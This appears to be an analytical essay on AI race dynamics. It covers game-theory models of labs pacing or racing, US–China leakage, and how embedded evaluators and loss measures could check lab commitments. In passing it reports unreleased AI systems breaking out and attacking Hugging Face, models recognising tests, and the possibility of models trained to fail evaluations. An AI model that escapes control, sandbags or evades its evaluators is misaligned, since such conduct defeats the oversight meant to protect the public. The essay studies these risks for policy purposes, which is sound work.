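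If the leader slows below 6 points a year, the follower eventually overtakes it, because the follower can gain 6 points a year without copying anything. With the leader at 5 points a year, the follower would need almost two years to catch up.

The example also applies to the worry that self-improving AI will leave followers behind. If the leader's speed doubles, the gap triples from 6 points to 18 but the lag grows only from six months to nine, so someone tracking only the lag would miss most of the change.

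### Whether an American slowdown would slow China

The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This eventually happens in the example, where the leader slows from 12 points a year to 9 and the follower also ends up gaining 9.

It doesn't happen straight away, though. On the first day of the slowdown the gap is still 6 points, so the follower is still gaining 12 points a year. Over the first year, the leader gains 3 points fewer than it would have and the follower only about 1.1 points fewer. This 1.9-point difference is leakage, the ground that developers outside an agreement gain while its members hold back. Leakage continues until the gap has shrunk from 6 points to 3, and then stops. In a mild slowdown, the leader therefore loses part of its lead once, and most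 of the loss comes early.

The size of the loss depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from its own work rather than from copying. The three followers below all start six months behind but rely on copying to different degrees.

| Follower's own progress | Copying rate per point of gap | If the leader slows to 9 points a year | If the leader stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points a year | 1.67 | Lag settles at 5.6 months | Follower catches up in 13 months |
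| 6 points a year | 1 | Lag settles at 4 months | Follower catches up in 8 months |
| 10 points a year | 0.33 | Follower overtakes after about 3 years | Follower catches up in 7 months |

If the leader slowed down, a follower that depends heavily on copying would slow down almost as much, and the leader would lose very little of its lead. A follower that does most of its own research would eventually overtake the leader. Measuring the lag can't show which kind of follower a rival is, because the lag is six months in both cases. People may therefore agree on how far behind China is and still disagree about whether the United States can safely slow down.

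The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. That is closest to the first row, so the group must think most of China's speed comes from copying. This is plausible if the American official who spoke to Reuters was right about distillation. If the people familiar with Chinese developers were right, China may be closer to the second or third row, and a long American slowdown would be riskier than the group expects.

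The group also points out that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That would require American officials to know how good China's unreleased models were. The decision would also have to come well before China caught up, because a new frontier model takes months to train.

How labs slow down also affects leakage. If American labs slowed their research but kept selling their best models, Chinese labs could keep distilling them until there was little left to learn. If the American labs also withheld their models, copying would be harder, but outsiders would also find it harder to judge the gap. Better security during a slowdown would preserve more of the lead. In the example, if the leader slows to 9 points a year and the copying rate halves, the gap stays at 6 points and the lag grows to eight months.

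Leakage within the United States could be faster. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down and Meta did not, Meta could buy as many chips as it could afford and hire researchers frustrated by the slower pace. Meta was only about nine weeks behind in April, so it would have less catching up to do than most Chinese labs.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured the two quantities that matter most in the example: how fast Chinese labs would advance without American models, papers and methods, and how much each point of the gap adds to their speed. The share of copying that comes from distillation, as opposed to theft, staff moves or publication, is also unknown, and so is the gap between unreleased models. Pruet and colleagues list two more open questions: how much computing and research it takes to reach important levels of capability, and how the cost of frontier AI will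 change.

The copying rate may not be constant. A follower might copy small improvements easily but be unable to use a breakthrough that requires ten times as many chips. AI that does research could also speed up a follower's own progress, especially if the follower can download a good open-weight model.

The November chip rule will provide some evidence about whether Chinese labs can make up for missing chips by copying American models. If Chinese releases slow down while American models keep improving, that would suggest they can't. But American labs and agencies began cracking down on distillation at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

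## When self-interested firms would hold back

A lab that slows down loses less ground if its rivals slow down too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange and uses game theory to examine why such an agreement is so hard to reach. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

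### The prisoner's dilemma and a shared disaster

Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when its payoffs meet two conditions: each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the others do, and everyone would do better if nobody defected. Hassabis's answer suggests that the payoffs may not meet the first condition, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would defect even if certain that the other would cooperate. Hassabis gave up nothing by saying he would not, but a disaster could ruin the lab that caused it along with everyone else, which is a reason to take him seriously.

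A shared risk of disaster changes the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for the racing view. Suppose that any racing, by one side or both, has a probability *d* of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The payoff from racing alone then falls from 4 to 4 × (1 − *d*), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once *d* is above 25%. Above that level, a side that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a side that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing is then worth 2 × (1 − *d*), while holding back alone is worth 0 and doesn't prevent the disaster. The game has become a stag hunt, as it did at the last step of their argument.

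*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. It allows for the downsides of the race to exceed the benefits of winning, and calculates how large those downsides must be before a moratorium is in a state's own interest.

These games allow each side only one decision. Real labs can watch each other and change speed as they go.

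### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper finished in September, models firms that can do this. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its progress so far, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually pass it.

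A disaster can happen only when the frontier is above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive, may jump as the frontier crosses the threshold and may keep rising as the frontier advances.

Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate *e*^(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. Development costs nothing in the model, so the only reason to slow down is fear of the disaster.

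Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where it stands:

- If it is behind, it races until it catches up.
- If it is ahead, it chooses how far to go beyond the threshold and then pauses until either its rival or the threshold catches up. If the threshold is too far behind, it races forever.
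- If the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move at its speed, *g*. If they start slightly above it they pause and wait for it, but if they start far above it they race.

### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose both firms start level, exactly at the threshold. Let *r* be 0.10 a year, *g* be 0.5, and α − β (the growth in profit when both firms race) be 0.06 a year. These numbers are invented.

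If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.03 a year, half the rate if both race, with no risk of disaster. Each dollar of current annual profit is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about $14.30, in present value. If both race, profits grow at 0.06 a year. A constant hazard *h* of disaster reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so each dollar is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + *h*), or 1/(0.04 + *h*).

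| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 14.3 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.03 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 14.3 | 11.1 | 39% |

At a hazard just below 0.03, both firms would rather race, even though that means about a one-in-four chance of disaster within a decade. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. If the disaster would also kill people outside the firms, the public would want them to pace at much lower hazards. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took such harm to others into account.

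### Why racing can survive when both firms would rather pace

The table compares what the firms get when they move together. It doesn't show what they would do, because each firm controls only its own speed. The test for an equilibrium is whether either firm could do better by changing its behaviour while the other keeps to its strategy. With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's test gives three regions:

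- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing from the threshold.
- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If the hazard rises as the frontier moves further from the threshold, the same test applies to the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

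Applying the test to the example requires separate values for α and β. If α is 0.12 and β is 0.06, the cutoffs are 0.03 and 0.06. At a hazard of 0.05, each firm gets 14.3 from pacing and 11.1 from racing, but racing is still an equilibrium.

The two cutoffs differ because a firm that slows alone gives up more profit for the safety it gains. When both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each loses 0.06 a year of profit growth from its own slower progress but gains 0.03 from its rival's slower progress. Each firm's net loss is 0.03 a year, so slowing together is worthwhile if it removes a hazard above 0.03. A firm that slows when its rival never does loses the full 0.06, and it gains safety only while it is ahead, because otherwise its rival pushes the frontier past the threshold anyway.

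Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. A high enough hazard therefore rules out the racing equilibrium here. It couldn't in the one-decision game, because one firm holding back alone never prevented the disaster.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a leader with a small lead stands at the threshold. It slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, so the leader starts racing again. Its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing all along. If the rival had joined it in pacing, its payoff would have been about 0.370. The leader would therefore do better to try slowing down if it thought the chance of the rival joining it was more than about one in six.

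Firms can also become unwilling to hold back once their models are above the threshold. Those models stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms give up growth while they wait and still bear the risk. At a hazard of 0.05 in the first example, level firms would wait up to about 3.6 years for the threshold to catch up. If it would take longer, they prefer to race, though they would have been willing to pace had they started at the threshold.

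Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.012 and 0.024, and a hazard of 0.05 would rule out racing. But this result depends on the hazard jumping as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead grows steadily from zero, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

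### Hidden internal models

In the analysis so far, each firm knows its rival's exact capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if a firm can keep a new model internal for a fixed time before releasing it, so its rival sees its progress late.

Suppose each firm promises to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if it catches the other racing. If the release lag is *L* years, a firm that breaks the promise can race for *L* years before its rival finds out. By then it has gained a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*), which the rival can't close because neither firm can go faster than full speed. A longer lag lets a firm gain more by cheating and gives it less reason to fear being caught.

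If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it however long the lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag, which in the first example is about 14 years at a hazard of 0.05, two and a half years at 0.035 and six months at 0.031. A lag of a few months would therefore matter only if the hazard were barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

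But six per cent a year is very slow growth for an AI company. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, each limit would be a tenth as long, and the first two would be about 17 months and three months. Labs could plausibly keep a model internal for three months.

The model probably understates the problem in two ways. It assumes AI systems are harmless until release, but the OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased. It also assumes that using a hidden system doesn't help a firm's research, so a secret lead can't compound as it might under recursive self-improvement.

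Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance through embedded evaluators. This gives firms their own reason to host outside evaluators, apart from any benefit to the public.

### When knowing more about a rival makes the race worse

An older and better-known model gives the opposite result. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that a race could become more dangerous as the teams learned more about one another. More teams and more enmity between them could also increase the danger.

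In this model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the best performance always wins and deploys its AI. The probability that the AI works safely equals the team's chosen level of safety, and if it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. Enmity, also from 0 to 1, measures how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival whose AI works safely. At 1, this is as bad as the disaster.

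If two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. Two teams that discover they are nearly level therefore give up almost all their safety. If they hadn't known, each would have had less reason to think that a small cut in safety would decide the race.

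*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up but adds luck. The team with the better performance is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A team with a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 73% of the time if it is 10.

They compare races in which two teams know neither team's capability, only their own, or both. Learning a rival's capability can reduce risk, because a team that is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win, and one that is far behind may see that cutting safety is pointless. It can also raise risk if the teams find that they are close. In their main example, revealing both capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Armstrong and colleagues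 had assumed extreme decisiveness, where the better performer always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without showing it, and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build more. By 1961 the United States had learned it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But it still built more than 1,000 by 1965, which doesn't fit the idea that a country relaxes when it discovers a large lead.

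*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that people take more risks with safety when they are behind. Participants in a game chose unsafe development more often when they trailed or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment did not study decisions at real labs.

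Two assumptions explain most of the disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh. The first is about how much a tiny advantage is worth. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first firm to finish wins, however small its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits from whatever capability they have, so a slightly better AI system brings only slightly more profit.

The second difference is whether firms can respond to each other. In the older models, each team chooses its level of safety once. It can learn from news about a rival how close the race is, but it can't use that news to reward restraint or punish cheating. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both, so the useful news for them is what their rival is doing now. Labs might therefore gain from proving that they are keeping to an agreed pace, but make matters worse by publishing how close they are to one another.

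Even firms that can respond don't always benefit from faster news. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay, and that the rival may be a type that never stops. In their example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the rational type. If the unit of time is a year, disaster would strike after one year of racing on average.

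If each firm takes more than about 2.3 years on average to learn that the other has stopped, two rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment, though they might also race forever. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, neither firm stops, because news arrives fast enough that each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop. Stopping first in the hope that the rival will follow is worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 years. Better monitoring that doesn't shorten the delay this much could therefore do harm, if the firms trust each other as little as they do here.

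### Sharing knowledge with a rival that is behind

A leader could also give the laggard a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a bargain between two states based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian technology in return for restraint.

In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and has a small chance of producing transformative AI, which brings the winner a lasting gain and does the loser lasting harm.

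Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they return to racing permanently. If both sides keep it, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

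When ordinary discoveries bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without being offered anything. When the benefits are larger, the laggard will race without a bargain however far behind it is, and the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind thinks it can win and refuses, while a leader three or more discoveries ahead feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap will prevent a race.

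A larger penalty for losing can help the bargain hold. When Stafford and Trager lower that penalty from 4 to 1 in the same example, the bargain fails whatever the size of the gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can unravel, though it seems simpler than sharing technology. The laggard falls further behind as the payments continue, and once it is too weak to threaten anyone, the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it races while it still has a chance. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

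Stafford and Trager considered versions of the bargain in which the laggard can do research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries. Agreements remained possible in both, though under fewer conditions. A laggard has less reason to cheat if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely enough to expose the cheating. The bargain would therefore be harder to keep if both sides expected a breakthrough within a year or two.

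The treaty's record only partly supports the bargain. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. The promise of civilian technology helped persuade countries to sign, and one study found that signatories were less likely to start a weapons programme. But Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. Separating harmless AI research from dangerous research may be even harder.

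For labs, the important condition is that the laggard gives up the prize. Internal model transparency would give rivals the leader's newest model without requiring restraint in return, so Stafford and Trager's results don't support it. The bargain they describe is closer to OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a lab that was about to succeed. The bargain also doesn't slow the leader's own research, so any dangers from that research remain.

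### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but more than two labs are racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result for firms that see each other perfectly holds for any number of firms. The last firm still going would choose to stop, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first. They don't extend their results on delay and mistrust in the same way. If a lab had five rivals and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is about 59%.

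The models also treat the disaster as total. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm loses everything in a disaster, so it has a strong motive to be careful. The July breakout harmed outside companies but left OpenAI in business. A firm that expects to survive an accident and pay for only part of the damage has less reason to slow down than the firms in the models.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a government may fear domination by a rival more than lost income, which corresponds to high enmity in the older models. It can also subsidise its labs, order them to stop or sabotage a rival's data centres. None of these models includes both firms and governments, so we cannot use them to predict what happens if two American labs are willing to pace themselves but the US government wants them to race.

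*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also leaves out the effect of firms' safety work, since its threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do. Real labs decide how much to spend on safety, and some of what they learn helps their rivals, so each may be tempted to leave the work to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this free-riding when the loser's safety choices matter as well as the winner's.

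Pausing could also slow safety research if researchers need more capable models to make progress. In the first example, evenly matched firms one unit above the threshold would wait two years for it to catch up. If safety advanced only half as fast during the pause, the wait would be four years. That is longer than the 3.6 years they would tolerate, so they would race. Moving staff from capabilities to safety, as Anthropic did in November, would shorten the wait if it made the threshold rise faster.

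Finally, the analysis assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, but labs disagree about both. In the example, a firm that put the hazard at 0.01 would race even if it were sure that its rival would pace. A rival that put the hazard at 0.05 would then have no reason to hold back alone, although it would have paced with a firm that shared its estimate.

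## Whether rivals can check each other's promises

Two labs may agree about the danger and still race, because neither can see whether the other is holding back. The evidence they would need depends on what they have promised. The table lists four things a checker might have to establish, from easiest to hardest.

| What a checker must establish | Agreements that depend on it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
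| How much computing power a lab uses, and for what | A pause; minimum shares for customers and safety research | Safety research and capability research can look alike |
| Which models staff use internally | A wait before a new model can do AI research; internal model transparency | A lab can leave a model off the list |
| How fast capabilities are rising | Pacing by capability thresholds | Labs disagree about the measure and can influence all the candidates |
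| Whether a lab has disclosed everything | Total research transparency; sharing of safety findings | A missing result may leave no trace |

This ranking is a judgement. Computing power comes first because data centres are large and inspectors can count the chips in them. It's harder to tell what the chips are doing, so a complete pause is easier to check than a rule that reserves a share of computing for safety. A model that staff use every day leaves logs, and many employees know it exists, but a checker needs access to the logs and the employees. The parties can't check the speed of progress until they agree on what to measure. Complete disclosure is probably the hardest to check, since an important result may fit in a paragraph and a researcher can keep it out of the files.

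### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July breakout, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the lab responds to warnings and whether it monitors every use of the model, and testers can't learn either from the model alone. Some models also recognise when they are being tested.

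Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cites banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Those supervisors work for the state and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and can withdraw their access.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

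A team from METR began receiving employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has had early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the lab they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though labs let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Accenture meets Anthropic's standard less clearly because it makes money by helping businesses use AI.

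METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic could therefore remove much of the evidence for a verdict that METR publishes.

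That happened with METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, most of which predated the new access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, in which METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR did have the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

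Even so, the public learned that Anthropic's private risk report was less certain than its public one about the speed-up in the company's research. In August, the public report had put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

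In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if the independence rules for accountants applied. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that these ties don't stop it from speaking out, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

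Labs also have a legitimate reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator's systems might leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security.

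### How far other labs have followed

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, the company announced a more limited pilot with four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for attempts by models to subvert their own safeguards. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce is reviewing the company's alignment tests.

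Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and transcripts |
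| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings, but the public will get results only for released models. The committee could therefore learn of a fault like the one behind the July breakout without rival labs learning of it.

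Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise.

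Google and Meta have done less in public. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a one-month pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents the companies use internally. Both have also signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators, but neither the pilot nor the accord gives evaluators lasting access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

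Evaluators also need employees who will speak to them freely. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

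The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These statements don't show who is right. A lab can support outside evaluation and still punish an employee who shares secrets carelessly, and OpenAI signed its agreement with METR only weeks later. Whoever is right, employees who think they could lose their jobs over a conversation with an evaluator may become more cautious and leave out details that would help the evaluator decide where to look.

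OpenAI's rules for Apollo can be read in the same two ways. A list of approved staff may reassure the employees on it that they are allowed to talk, but it also lets OpenAI choose who talks to Apollo. Requiring OpenAI to confirm what staff say protects against rumours but gives the company some control over testimony against it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which IFP recommends, would give employees a safeguard that doesn't depend on their employer.

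### Measuring the speed of progress

Evaluators with full access would still have to decide what to measure. They could use a benchmark index such as Epoch's. Using Anthropic's version of it, METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals.

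Whether an acceleration shows up can also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI checked four measures for an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived. One of them, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no sign of it. A lab that wanted to look slow could therefore favour tests like this one. It could also give its models little time to think, submit only its public models, or train a model to fail the tests.

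Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems, because it measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. The reported loss is the average over text that the model did not see in training. A model that always gave the correct next piece a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, in this case 2.

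In November, Pachocki published this measure for 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onward, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

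This doesn't prove that AI research is now seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would make part of the jump a one-off. Benchmark indices haven't shown a similar break. METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis, from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

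A lab could also keep its loss flat while its models improved. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. A simpler trick would be to choose a test text that no model can fully predict. If 30% of the text were random strings, the measured improvement would be 30% smaller. An evaluator could prevent this by running every lab's models on a secret text, but would need access to the untuned models.

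The share of research done by AI is closest to what people fear about recursive self-improvement, but it's the hardest of the three to define. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) tried several economic models and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion.

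Surveys of staff don't settle the question either. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Its later estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is also a judgement. A lab could make AI's share look smaller by counting work as human whenever a person approved it, or by leaving out the planning that AI did before anyone wrote code.

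An evaluator would learn most by using all three measures, because they have different weaknesses. For example, if a lab moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its loss might stay flat, but its benchmark scores would probably rise.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish comparable data, but they haven't agreed on a limit. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But each lab still reports its own results, and rivals can't rerun the tests.

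Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on chips would not capture.

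Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica highlights two of them. A loss limit would give labs a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own alignment problems. Labs could also develop better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance quickly when it rose.

They also differ on when to slow down. OpenAI's rule would apply when a lab was about to train a model that predicts text better than the current limit allows. Anthropic is more concerned about AI improving itself without human oversight, and its rule would apply when a lab had finished a stronger model and wanted to use it for research. A lab could follow OpenAI's rule while handing most of its research to existing models, or follow Anthropic's by waiting to use its next model for research, even if that model was a very large jump. Euronews'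 *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the two companies still disagreed on both questions on 8 December.

### Checking between the United States and China

American labs can at least appeal to the same courts and let in the same evaluators, but the United States and China would need checks that work even if each expects the other to cheat.

Plan A requires at least that each government can see how the other uses its computing power. To verify a complete shutdown, inspectors could compare the chips each side declared with those they found on site, without seeing any code. If training continued, auditors would also need the research centres' logs and have to check that whatever left the inference centres was a model's output. The AI Futures Project argues that publishing the logs would help, because a cheat can more easily outwit a few overworked auditors than predict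 what the public will look for.

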